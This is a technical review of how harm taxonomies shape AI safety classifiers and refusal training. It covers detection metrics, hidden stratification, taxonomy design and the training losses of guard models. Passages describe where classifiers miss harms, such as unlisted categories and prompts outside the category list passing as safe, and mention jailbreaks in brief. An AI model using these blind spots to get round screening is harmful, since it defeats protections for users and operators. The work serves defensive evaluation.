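# Fine-Grained Harm Taxonomies in Safety Classifiers and Refusal Training

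## Safety classifiers, refusal training and the problem of unlisted harms

A harm taxonomy is a list of the kinds of harm that an AI developer wants a language model to avoid, with a definition for each. Typical entries are fraud, self-harm, hate speech and cyber attacks. Some taxonomies divide these into subcategories, such as investment scams under fraud. Developers use the lists to label training data for safety classifiers, which screen users' messages and the language model's answers. They also use them to organise the example conversations that teach a language model to refuse. In both cases, the result is usually a binary decision to allow or refuse a request. How much a detailed list improves that decision is an open question, especially for harms that are not on the list.

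### Screening a model and changing a model

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, labels a text as safe or unsafe. Many classifiers also return a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the cutoff above which the system blocks the text. The text may be the user's request, the model's response, or both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks only the request, before the language model begins to answer, while the classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) can check the request or the response. Checking the request saves the computation needed to generate a bad response, but the classifier can use only the user's words. Checking the response can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. This check can also run while the model is still generating the answer. *SalamahBench* (2026) distinguishes classifiers that wait for the complete response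 from those that label it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which lets the operator cut an answer off midway.

Refusal training puts the safeguard inside the language model. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with answers that decline or respond safely, and trains the model on the pairs until it produces such answers by itself. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that this behaviour is expensive to change because it sits in the model's weights, and that an attacker who gets round it meets no further obstacle. Their classifier, which the security company Sangfor runs in front of customers' models, is small enough to retrain in about six hours on eight graphics processors. Many deployments use both refusal training and a classifier.

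The taxonomy enters training through the labels on the examples. A coarse label marks a text only as safe or unsafe, while a fine label also names the harm category or subcategory. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 systems for screening requests and responses, includes a request for a strategy to take credit for a coworker's work. Its coarse label is "unsafe", and its fine label is "unsafe, Integrity & Quality", the benchmark's category for plagiarism, academic dishonesty, credential fraud and spam. A more detailed taxonomy might add a subcategory for dishonesty at work.

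The same text can carry labels at several levels of detail. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions. The classifier's training data can pair one violent message with questions about whether it is unsafe, whether it promotes violence, and whether it promotes violence toward children. An operator who only wants to block the message needs just the first answer, so the other questions are useful to that operator only if training on them improves that answer.

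### Measures of performance

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and it is high only when both are high. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a language model after refusal training, the usual measure is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer.

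Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on what share of the texts are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate is correct in about 99% of its flags. In live traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful, only about 9% of its flags are correct, because harmless requests so greatly outnumber harmful ones. Recall and the false positive rate do not change with this mix, so they are safer to compare across datasets.

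A classifier's detection rate depends on the cutoff for calling a request harmful. Qwen3Guard, a family of open classifiers, has an intermediate verdict, "controversial". When Waibl and colleagues counted that verdict as harmful, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 94.9% of harmful requests; when they counted it as safe, it caught 82.3%. AUC avoids the choice of cutoff, but two classifiers with nearly perfect AUC can still differ in how much they catch at the very low false positive rates that a product can tolerate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) therefore recommends publishing at least one result at a fixed, low false positive rate beside any AUC.

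A classifier with fine-grained labels can be scored on whether it flags a harmful request at all, or on whether it flags the request under the correct category. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports both measures for a classifier with 14 category scores, at cutoffs that hold the false positive rate to 5%. The classifier flags 78.6% of harmful requests if any of the 14 scores can trigger the flag, and 75.3% if only the score for the correct category counts. The 3.3-point difference comes from requests flagged only under a wrong category, mostly where categories overlap, such as illegal activities and fraud. A system that blocks every flagged request would still block these, so a paper that measures category accuracy may report a weakness or an improvement that has no effect on the safe-or-unsafe decision.

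### Hidden stratification

An average can be good while one part of it is very bad. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful requests. Of these, 950 are of common kinds, and the classifier catches 98% of them, which makes 931. The other 50 are of a rare kind, and it catches 40% of those, which makes 20. Overall recall is 951 out of 1,000:

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%

The failure is not visible in the overall recall of 95.1%. Overall recall would be 93.1% if the classifier missed all 50 of the rare requests and 98.1% if it caught them all, a difference of five points. Good products differ by that much or less. In *BELLS-O*, the five systems with the highest recall on harmful requests are within two points of one another.

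Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model they studied detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994 and an overall recall of 0.981. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type. Recall was 0.911 on fractures of the cervical type, which made up 13% of the cases, and 0.900 on subtle ones, which made up 6%.

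In their more troubling case, a model was trained to detect collapsed lungs. About 80% of the positive test images showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model reached an AUC of 0.94 on patients with a drain but only 0.77 on those without one, the untreated patients whose lives are in danger. The coarse label had rewarded the model for detecting the treatment. A safety classifier trained only on coarse labels could fail in the same way by relying on hostile vocabulary, which accompanies most harmful requests but is missing from the politely worded ones.

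Safety classifiers do show such gaps. Waibl and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into each of 11 categories, so that each category counted equally in the average. OpenAI's omni-moderation, a free moderation service, caught 74.1% of all harmful requests but only 38.0% of those in the category for scams, psychological manipulation and misinformation. On harmful responses, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 82.3% overall and 43.0% in the category for dishonest work. With 100 examples per category, the category figures are uncertain by up to about ten points either way, too little to explain the gaps. The scores do not reveal the cause, which could be scarce training examples or a developer's decision to leave such content out of its policy.

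Labels can help with only some of the causes of poor performance on a subclass. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) separates inherent hardness from imbalance. Some subclasses are hard because they closely resemble the opposite class, and relabelling can't remove the resemblance. For example, a request to write a persuasive sales letter may look much like a request to write a fraudulent one. Other subclasses are rare, and ordinary training gives them little weight because it minimises average error. Where subclass labels exist, training methods that give extra weight to the worst-performing subclass can correct much of this second problem.

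All of this assumes that someone has named the subclass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call labelling subclasses in advance "schema completion" and warn that it offers no protection when the schema omits an important subclass. The same limit applies to a harm taxonomy. A developer can measure recall on fraud because someone listed fraud as a category and collected examples of it.

### What counts as a new harm

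Research on safety classifiers often speaks of "unseen" or "novel" harms, and the words cover situations that call for different abilities.

A new subtype of harm falls inside a category the taxonomy already lists. For example, a taxonomy might include fraud, with training data that contains phishing emails and fake invoices, before people start asking for help with scams that use cloned voices. These requests fit the existing definition of fraud, but the classifier has no examples of them, so it has to generalize slightly beyond the kinds of fraud it was trained on.

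An unlisted harm is one that no category used in training covers. Ming and colleagues found several in Sangfor's live traffic, including requests for help with gambling, which were absent from the training data of the company's classifier. These requests looked ordinary. The classifier caught 42.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 52.4. On two kinds of misinformation, also absent from its training data, F1 was 21.6 and 61.0. The same classifier scored between 77 and 94 on six general benchmarks, so a buyer could not have detected these weaknesses from those scores alone.

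Users can also express a listed harm in an unfamiliar form, such as role-play or an archaic style. Here the Sangfor classifier failed in the opposite direction, by flagging too much. It caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests, which would look like excellent generalisation if recall were the only measure, but it also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones.

Moving to a new dataset can expose a classifier to prompts in an unfamiliar form even without an attacker, since each dataset has its own authors, typical length and vocabulary. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares two public datasets, AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix. For about 93% of the WildGuardMix test prompts, even the closest AEGIS2.0 training prompt shared little vocabulary with them (a word-overlap score below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). The source of the data can also inflate a system's score. In an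 early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, and the researchers grew suspicious because another Mistral model had written part of the test set. After they had the 380 machine-written harmful requests paraphrased, the score dropped to 94%, while no other system's result changed materially. A system's score may therefore rise or fall with how familiar a dataset's wording is, even when the harms are the same.

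Whether a harm counts as a new subtype or as unlisted depends on the taxonomy. Ming and colleagues treat misinformation about territorial sovereignty as a category their classifier had not covered. Waibl and colleagues place all misinformation under "Harmful Manipulation", so the same requests would be a new subtype in their taxonomy. Their "Illegal Activities" category also includes unlawful acts that no other category covers, which leaves few crimes formally unlisted. But a broad definition does not supply examples, and a classifier may do no better on a harm covered only by a catch-all category than on an unlisted one.

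A harm is "unlisted" only in the safety training. Most of these classifiers start from a general language model that was already trained on a lot of text about gambling, propaganda and many other subjects. The classifier may therefore have ample information about a subject but no training signal that links it to the label "unsafe".

### Two hypotheses about fine labels

There are two accounts of what a classifier gains from fine labels, and they lead to different expectations about unlisted harms.

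On one account, fine labels teach a model something general about harm. To tell fraud from harassment and harassment from incitement, a model has to represent what makes each one wrong, whether that is deceiving a victim, frightening one, or urging others to attack. Those elements also occur in harms that nobody has listed. A model trained only on coarse labels could rely on cruder signals, as the X-ray model did with chest drains. If this account is right, a classifier trained on fine labels should catch more of an entirely new kind of harm than one trained on the same texts with coarse labels.

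The other account is that fine labels help a classifier draw boundaries only around the listed kinds of harm. A label that separates fraud from harassment gives no information about harms that are neither. Training might then produce a set of narrow detectors, each good at its own category, and anything that triggered none of them would pass as safe. Recall would improve on listed harms and perhaps on their new subtypes, but on unlisted harms it would stay the same or even fall.

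Both accounts could be partly true, with the balance depending on how similar a new harm is to an old one. An experiment to distinguish them has to vary only the detail of the labels, keeping the texts, the amount of data and the underlying model the same, and then measure recall on a category absent from training, at a fixed false positive rate. Good performance on an absent category can't distinguish them by itself, because coarse labels can produce it too. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* was trained on safe-or-unsafe labels and marks on the words that made a prompt unsafe, but not on harm categories. It still did about as well on fraud, violence and disinformation after the researchers removed those topics from its training data, though its F1 on copyright violations fell from 87.3 to 62.2.

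Most published gains from finer taxonomies come from experiments that changed several things at once. *Shieldstral* added training examples generated from a detailed taxonomy, and F1 on a separately designed taxonomy rose from 61.1 to 84.4. That test measured whether the classifier could tell one harm from a neighbouring one. But the change added about 4.4 million examples as well as finer labels, so either could explain the gain.

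## How harm taxonomies are drawn up and how finely they divide harm

A label can be no finer than the taxonomy it comes from, and taxonomies vary widely in size. Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial moderation service, has four categories of harmful content, according to Microsoft. The research taxonomy AIR 2024 has 314 classes at its lowest level, and HaloGuard 1.0 has 2,940 subcategories. Much of this variation exists because the taxonomies serve different purposes and draw on different source material.

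### Where the categories come from

Some taxonomies start from law and company policy. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) bases its taxonomy on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Researchers read every line, extracted each named risk, and merged entries that differed only in wording. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented entries. OpenAI, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. Legal, medical and financial advice became shared classes, and accounting, which only Google had mentioned, became a class of its own. The researchers then grouped the resulting 314 classes into 45 broader ones, those into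 16, and those into four. A safety benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), uses the same four levels.

A list made this way contains whatever regulators and company lawyers had already written down. Classes such as subverting state authority come mainly from Chinese documents, while classes such as discouraging people from voting fit European and American rules better. AIR 2024 warns that wider coverage is not necessarily good, since some of the Chinese entries amount to censorship. The sources also change. OpenAI's 2024 usage policies dropped the 2023 version's entries on depictions of violence and on warfare.

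Many developers start from earlier taxonomies. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, spent ten weeks on its first list. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the working group reviewed more than 25 taxonomies and more than 50 safety datasets, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. For *AEGIS2.0* (2025), Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA built their core categories from those that overlapped with the lists of OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons. Borrowing makes results easier to compare, but a harm that every earlier list left out will probably be missing from the new one too.

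A third source is misuse that has already happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) includes a taxonomy that Li and colleagues based on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Ming and colleagues found their gambling category in Sangfor's live traffic. Ghosh and colleagues relied on their annotators, who could choose "Other" when no listed category fitted an unsafe text and then either pick from further candidates or describe the hazard in free text. The researchers later standardised these answers into nine more categories, including Fraud/Deception, Malware and Manipulation. Observed cases can reveal harms that no policy mentions, but only after someone has noticed an attempt.

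### Seven taxonomies compared

The MLCommons list is the closest thing the field has to a common standard. *AILuminate* (2025) presents the current version, which supports a benchmark that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. The list has 12 categories in three groups: physical, nonphysical and contextual hazards. The contextual group contains sexual content and specialized advice, two categories that an operator may switch off where such content poses no problem. MLCommons uses the same 12 categories in its newer benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

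Meta based the categories of its Llama Guard classifiers on a version of the MLCommons list with 13 hazards. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, that model has 14 categories, the 13 hazards plus one that Meta added for abuse of the tools a model uses to run code. Llama Guard 4, described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, also has 14. The Meta and MLCommons lists have since diverged over elections, which have their own category in Llama Guard but are part of specialized advice in MLCommons's AILuminate.

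The safety benchmark S-Eval has a four-level hierarchy. Alibaba adopted it as a classifier's default policy, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lists its nine broad dimensions and the 28 categories below them.

| Taxonomy | Main use | Structure | Where fraud belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Moderating text and images | 4 categories, each with a severity scale | No category |
| BELLS-O | Testing safety classifiers | 11 categories | Harmful Manipulation; Illegal Activities; Integrity & Quality |
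| AILuminate v1.0 | Grading chatbots | 3 groups, 12 categories | Nonviolent Crimes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Screening prompts and responses | 14 categories | Non-Violent Crimes |
| AEGIS2.0 | Training safety classifiers | 12 core categories, 9 finer ones, "Other" | Fraud/Deception |
| S-Eval | Testing models; default policy of YuFeng-XGuard | 4 levels, with 9 dimensions and 28 categories | Property Infringement; Economic Crimes; Hacker Attack |
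| AIR 2024 | Comparing policies; testing models | 4 levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 classes | Several branches, including Fraudulent Schemes |

The nine "finer" categories in AEGIS2.0 cover harms that its 12 core categories missed, rather than subdividing the core categories in the way that investment scams are a subcategory of fraud. Some of them are very broad. "Illegal Activity" is a finer category, while "Guns/Illegal Weapons", which is plainly narrower, is a core one. An experiment that adds the nine to the 12 therefore widens the taxonomy as well as refining it. NVIDIA's later classifier, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, has 23 categories.

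### Why BELLS-O needed its own list

Waibl and colleagues looked for an existing taxonomy to use in BELLS-O but rejected the candidates. Some had more than 50 categories, too many for a benchmark that had to stay manageable. Others were not exhaustive enough. Some were skewed, with several categories for cyber attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment combined. On a test with equal numbers of requests per category, a skewed list gives a classifier several times as much credit for recognising malware as for recognising assault. Most of the taxonomies had also been designed for training rather than evaluation.

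Their own list has 11 categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber attacks; harm to minors; harmful manipulation; hate speech; illegal activities; integrity and quality; physical harm; privacy; self-harm; and sexual content. CBRN threats, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation correspond to systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The other eight came from a review of established taxonomies, including that of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of whether language models refuse unsafe requests. SORRY-Bench also supplied some of the test prompts.

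The resulting categories are still uneven, though less so than the lists they replaced. "Illegal Activities" covers trafficking, financial crime and every unlawful act without a category of its own, yet it has 100 requests, the same number as self-harm. The public datasets the team drew on also had too few suitable examples for two categories (harm to minors, and integrity and quality), so the team added machine-written requests.

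### Topic, severity and victim

Most categories divide harm by topic, such as weapons, drugs or privacy. But a history of chemical warfare and a recipe for nerve gas share a topic, and only the recipe is unsafe. Each definition must therefore also specify how a text has to treat the topic to count as harmful. For most crimes, *AILuminate* permits a response that describes the crime and forbids one that enables, encourages or endorses it. It makes an exception for fiction, so a character in a story may urge an accomplice to go through with a bank robbery. Its defamation rule covers living people and permits falsehoods about anyone who has been dead for at least 25 years.

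Azure AI Content Safety classifies text by severity as well as topic. It rates text from 0 to 7 in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Among Microsoft's examples for violence, the remark that some people just need to be slapped is at level 3, and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives is at level 7. An operator of a children's game can act at a lower level than an operator of a crime-fiction site. The four categories and eight levels give 32 possible labels, but the levels measure only severity, so they would not help a classifier distinguish one kind of violence from another.

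Some taxonomies also divide harm by victim. BELLS-O has a category for harm to minors, which covers endangerment, exploitation and sexual abuse. S-Eval has three categories for minors, one of which concerns minors who commit crimes. AIR 2024 goes furthest, pairing every discriminatory activity its researchers found with each of 20 protected characteristics, from race to pregnancy status, to make 60 classes of discrimination.

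Taxonomies usually mix these principles, which makes overlap hard to avoid. In AEGIS2.0, a message that threatens to publish intimate photographs of a 15-year-old could belong under Threat, Harassment, Sexual Minor or PII/Privacy (PII stands for personally identifiable information), depending on whether the annotator focuses on the act, the victim or the material.

### One label or several

MLCommons tried to make the categories in its first version mutually exclusive. Exclusive categories are easy to count, and each example contributes to exactly one score. But an annotator who has to choose between Threat and Sexual Minor for the message above will choose partly by chance, and a classifier trained on such labels will learn inconsistent boundaries between categories. The alternative is to allow several labels per example, as Ghosh and colleagues did and as Microsoft and Meta do in their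 classifiers.

AILuminate now avoids the problem when judging responses. Each test prompt belongs to one category, but the people who judge the chatbot's answer decide only whether it is unacceptable under any of the 12 categories. This simplifies their task and probably makes their judgments more consistent. It also means that a category's grade measures how often its prompts led to a violation of any kind, not just one in that category.

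Finer categories do not settle disagreement about the coarse label. In AEGIS2.0, where at least three people labelled each sample, agreement between annotators was about 74%. The annotators could mark ambiguous texts "Needs Caution", which lets the operator decide later whether to count them as safe.

### Catch-all classes

A catch-all class lets annotators record that a text is harmful when no named category fits. Without one, they have to put the text in the wrong category or mark it safe, and a classifier trained on harmful text marked safe learns the wrong label. Catch-all classes are older than most current guard models. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* describes 20 tags that Anthropic used for attacks on its models, including "Other".

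The drawback of a catch-all category is that its members may share only their absence from the rest of the list. Tax evasion, organ trafficking and illegal logging could all be "other unlawful acts", but examples of the first two reveal little about the third. Developers also cannot tell from a recall figure for "Other" which harms the classifier misses.

AEGIS2.0 shows how to make a catch-all category more useful. Its annotators explained what they put there, so the researchers could turn frequent explanations into named categories. The catch-alls in BELLS-O and AIR 2024 are permanent. The one in AIR 2024, "Other Unlawful/Criminal Activities", commits companies to very little detail and is one of only four level-3 classes that every company policy in the sample mentioned.

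### Fraud in three taxonomies

Suppose a dataset contains three requests: one for a phishing email that imitates a bank, one for a brochure advertising a fake investment fund, and one for a script to talk an elderly man out of his savings. A person would call all three fraud.

S-Eval splits them among three categories. It puts phishing under Hacker Attack, in the cybersecurity dimension, along with attacks that overload a website. It puts financial fraud under Economic Crimes, with money laundering, and fraud in general under Property Infringement, with theft and vandalism. The script probably belongs under Property Infringement, but the boundary between the last two categories is unclear, since the fake fund is also a way of taking people's property.

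Llama Guard 4 puts all three requests in one category, Non-Violent Crimes, which also includes burglary, arson, drug trafficking, unlicensed firearms and malware. Azure AI Content Safety has no category for them. Its four categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a politely written phishing email contains none of these.

S-Eval labels are easy to translate into Llama Guard 4 labels, but the distinction between phishing and investment fraud is lost. No rule works in the opposite direction, because a text labelled Non-Violent Crimes could belong to any of half a dozen S-Eval categories, so someone has to read it again. Translating labels into Azure's categories changes the coarse label itself, because a request that was unsafe under the original taxonomy has no unsafe label under Azure's.

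Two taxonomies can classify the same text differently even when their categories have matching names. Suppose a chatbot states the correct opening hours of a polling station without a disclaimer or a link to an official source. Under AILuminate's rules, the answer is a violation because it is unqualified advice on an electoral matter, and annotators are told to ignore whether such advice is true. Under Llama Guard 4, the answer is safe because the elections category covers only factually incorrect information. If the chatbot instead gives the wrong hours with a disclaimer, the answer is safe under AILuminate's rules and a violation under Llama Guard 4's.

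Anyone who pools datasets meets this problem on a large scale. For *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba's researchers combined training data from many public sources and used large language models to relabel all of it under the S-Eval taxonomy. Some samples changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the researchers removed some of these samples, about 10% of the data. They attribute the conflict to the sources' different safety standards, though some of the changes may have been errors by the relabelling models. A gain in accuracy after such relabelling could come from the finer categories or from the removal of contradictory examples.

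Translating between taxonomies also affects test scores. To check whether their classifier chose the right category on a dataset with OpenAI's labels, Ghosh and colleagues grouped the categories of both taxonomies into broad themes and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the same theme as the true label. They report accuracy as high as 94%. The grouping is reasonable, since profane text may also be hateful, but accuracy measured this way could be high even if the classifier often confused categories within a theme.

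### What a large number of classes shows

Of the 314 classes in AIR 2024, 132 (42%) come from crossing one list with another. Of these, 60 cover discrimination and 72 cover privacy violations. Each of the privacy classes pairs an activity with a type of sensitive data, and the researchers say that companies do not normally try to mitigate each of the 72 separately. Crossing lists is a good way to check that a test includes health data as well as location data, but it adds classes quickly without adding any new kind of wrongdoing.

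Other classes are near-synonyms. AIR 2024 has 11 classes under harassment, including bullying, intimidation, shaming, humiliation and trolling. No single company policy named more than six of them. The longer list combines the words that different companies chose, and the eleventh word probably covers little behaviour that the first ten do not.

A taxonomy can gain classes by dividing harms it already lists or by adding harms it lacked, but only adding harms extends its coverage. Splitting fraud into 50 kinds of scam adds 49 classes, but a taxonomy that did not cover gambling before the split still does not cover it. A single catch-all class like the one in BELLS-O can formally cover more crimes than several hundred named offences.

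A better test of coverage is to map several lists onto a common one, as the AIR 2024 researchers did with the documents they had collected. The policies of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 level-3 classes. The European Union's two main laws on AI and data mentioned 23 of the 45, and the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. These figures depend on the reference list, which contains only what 24 documents had mentioned by mid-2024, so a harm absent from all 24 does not affect the scores. The researchers also caution that a policy's coverage does not show how much the company does to prevent the harms it names.

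A detailed list lets a developer look for hidden stratification, provided that each class has enough examples. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts per category. Defamation has its own category, but Nonviolent Crimes covers six types of crime, so financial crime would have only about 170 prompts if they were spread evenly. A chatbot could do badly on those and still get a good grade for the category. Splitting the category would expose the failure, but the size of the test set limits how finely it can be split. If the 1,100 harmful requests in BELLS-O were divided among 314 classes, each class would have three or four, too few to measure recall reliably.

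## How category labels enter a classifier and become one verdict

A category label can influence a classifier only through training, and how it does so depends on the classifier's output. Some classifiers give a single score for "unsafe", some score each category, and others write their verdict as text. In every case, training reduces a loss, which measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

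Suppose a request for a brochure advertising a fake investment fund is labeled "unsafe, fraud" in the training data. A classifier's design affects what it can learn from the word "fraud".

### One binary output

The simplest classifier outputs p, the probability that a text is unsafe. If y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one, the loss is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For the brochure this reduces to −ln p. The word "fraud" has no effect on the loss, so a taxonomy can help this design only by guiding the choice of training texts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), for example, organised 478,532 training responses under the 2,940 subcategories of HaloGuard 1.0, but its classifier learns only "safe" or "unsafe".

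The classifier scores a response after every token. Each unsafe training response has a mark where the harm begins, and the tokens before the mark count as safe. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all tokens, with extra weight on those within 16 tokens of the mark. The output layer's weights all start at zero, so both classes initially get a probability of 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

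In the first round of training, the classifier learned a shortcut. About 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from their first token, so it could score well by judging the user's request and ignoring the answer. When Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They then trained a copy on 106,043 more responses, written as matched safe and unsafe answers, and averaged the two models' weights. Mean F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. Category labels would probably not have removed the shortcut, because a request for a fraudulent brochure reveals the category as well as the intent.

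### One choice among exclusive classes

A second design treats "safe" and the harm categories as exclusive classes. The classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss is −ln p_c, where c is the correct class. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images and text, describes an output of this kind with 16 labels, including "none" for safe items.

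Suppose the classifier gives the brochure a probability of 0.40 for "safe", 0.35 for fraud and 0.25 for other illegal activities. "Safe" is the most probable class, but the total probability of harm is 0.60. An operator who goes by the top class will let the request through, while one who adds up the harmful classes will block it. Finer categories make the first operator more likely to miss a harmful request because they spread the probability of harm over more classes.

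The loss for the brochure splits into two parts:

−ln P(fraud) = −ln P(unsafe) − ln P(fraud | unsafe)

1.05 = 0.51 + 0.54

The first part is the loss of a binary classifier. The second is the loss that the fine label adds, and it depends only on how the classifier divides probability among the harmful classes. This second part does not directly train the classifier to separate safe texts from unsafe ones, so the fine label can improve that decision only through the layers that both parts train. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard keeps the two parts separate. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it has one softmax output for risk level and another for category, and training skips the category loss when the true label is safe.

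Accuracy on harm categories and accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe decision do not always rise together. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers for Polish on 15 mutually exclusive classes, "safe" and the 14 hazards of Llama Guard 3. Adding about 135,000 examples to the training data of HerBERT, a small Polish language model, raised category F1 from 0.513 to 0.663 but safe-or-unsafe F1 only from 0.931 to 0.935. Adding the same examples when adapting Llama Guard 3 to Polish raised safe-or-unsafe F1 from 0.886 to 0.938 but lowered category F1 from 0.575 to 0.485. The experiment changed the training data but not how detailed the labels were, so it does not show the effect of finer labels.

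### A separate output for each category

A text can also belong to several categories at once. To allow for this, a classifier can have a separate yes-or-no output for each category. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns each raw score into a probability, and these probabilities need not add up to 1. The loss adds up the binary cross-entropy of every output:

−Σ_k [y_k ln p_k + (1 − y_k) ln(1 − p_k)]

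A safe text has y_k = 0 for every category. The brochure has a 1 for fraud and a 0 for every other category, so training on it also teaches the classifier to keep the hate and self-harm outputs low.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system, which has eight outputs on top of one shared language model. Five are for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and graphic violence. Each output has its own small network. The researchers found that this worked better than a single network with eight outputs because the categories interfered less with one another. This is a reason not to assume that categories always help each other in training.

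Rare categories are hard to learn when each category has its own output. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, only 0.09% of texts concerned self-harm, so the self-harm output would be trained on about 1,100 negative examples for every positive one. Markov and colleagues used the current version of the classifier to pick out texts worth labelling, which raised the share of self-harm texts to 1.85%.

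Another remedy is to give positive examples more weight in the loss. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, where they trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3, a process called distillation. Llama Guard 3 labelled about 97,000 prompts, and most of the small classifiers learned seven sigmoid outputs from those labels. Each category's weight was the square root of its ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. Self-harm, with about 1,300 examples, gets a weight of around 8. Without the weights, one of the smallest classifiers caught 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%, and its false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. The threshold stayed at 0.5, so part of the lost recall may reflect generally lower scores, which a lower threshold could have recovered.

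*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes separate outputs for different categories on top of a frozen language model, whose weights stay fixed during training. A developer can therefore retrain one output without affecting the others, but a label for one category cannot improve the score for another.

### A classifier that writes its verdict

In the fourth design, a language model reads the taxonomy and writes its answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) established this approach at Meta with a 7-billion-parameter model and six categories. The input contains numbered categories with descriptions of what each allows and forbids, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the AI model. The classifier first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", adds a line with the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning.

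A model of this kind normally trains on the cross-entropy of each token it should write, given the tokens before it. Leaving aside the line break, the loss for the brochure is

−ln P("unsafe" | input) − ln P("O3" | input, "unsafe")

This is the same division into coarse and fine parts as in the softmax design. The classifier also writes the verdict before the category, so it cannot use the category to reach the verdict.

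Inan and colleagues wanted the model to classify a text using only the categories in the prompt, so they varied the list from one training example to the next. With a fixed list, the model could have memorised the categories and ignored the prompt. For some examples, they removed a random number of categories the text did not violate and kept the label. For others, they removed every category the text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not learn to associate a number such as O3 with one category.

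Removing the violated categories trains the classifier to answer "safe" when a text is harmful but the prompt has no category for it. The method was meant to let operators supply their own rules, and this is the right behaviour for an operator who leaves out sexual content in order to permit it. But the classifier also learns to answer "safe" for harms the operator never thought to list, such as gambling scams.

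The probability of the first word serves as a score for the verdict. To score individual categories, Inan and colleagues ran the classifier once per category, with only that category in the prompt. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) instead adds up the probabilities of the answers in which a category could appear. This method identified categories more accurately than the list of categories the classifier wrote, which for Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.418 on the public dataset BeaverTails.

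Generative classifiers are also slow because they write out their answers. HaloGuard 1.0 was one, but Lenin and colleagues abandoned the format for version 2.0 because writing a label after every token of a response would have multiplied the computation.

### From category scores to one verdict

A classifier that outputs only category scores needs a rule to combine them into one verdict. Usually, a text is classified as unsafe if any category's score exceeds that category's threshold. If all categories share the same threshold, only the highest score needs to be checked. Inan and colleagues used the highest score in this way to compare Llama Guard with commercial services that return a score per category. Classifiers that output a verdict directly don't need this rule. A binary classifier outputs only the verdict, Llama Guard gives it as the first word of its output, and GLiGuard has a separate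 safe-or-unsafe output in addition to its 14 category outputs.

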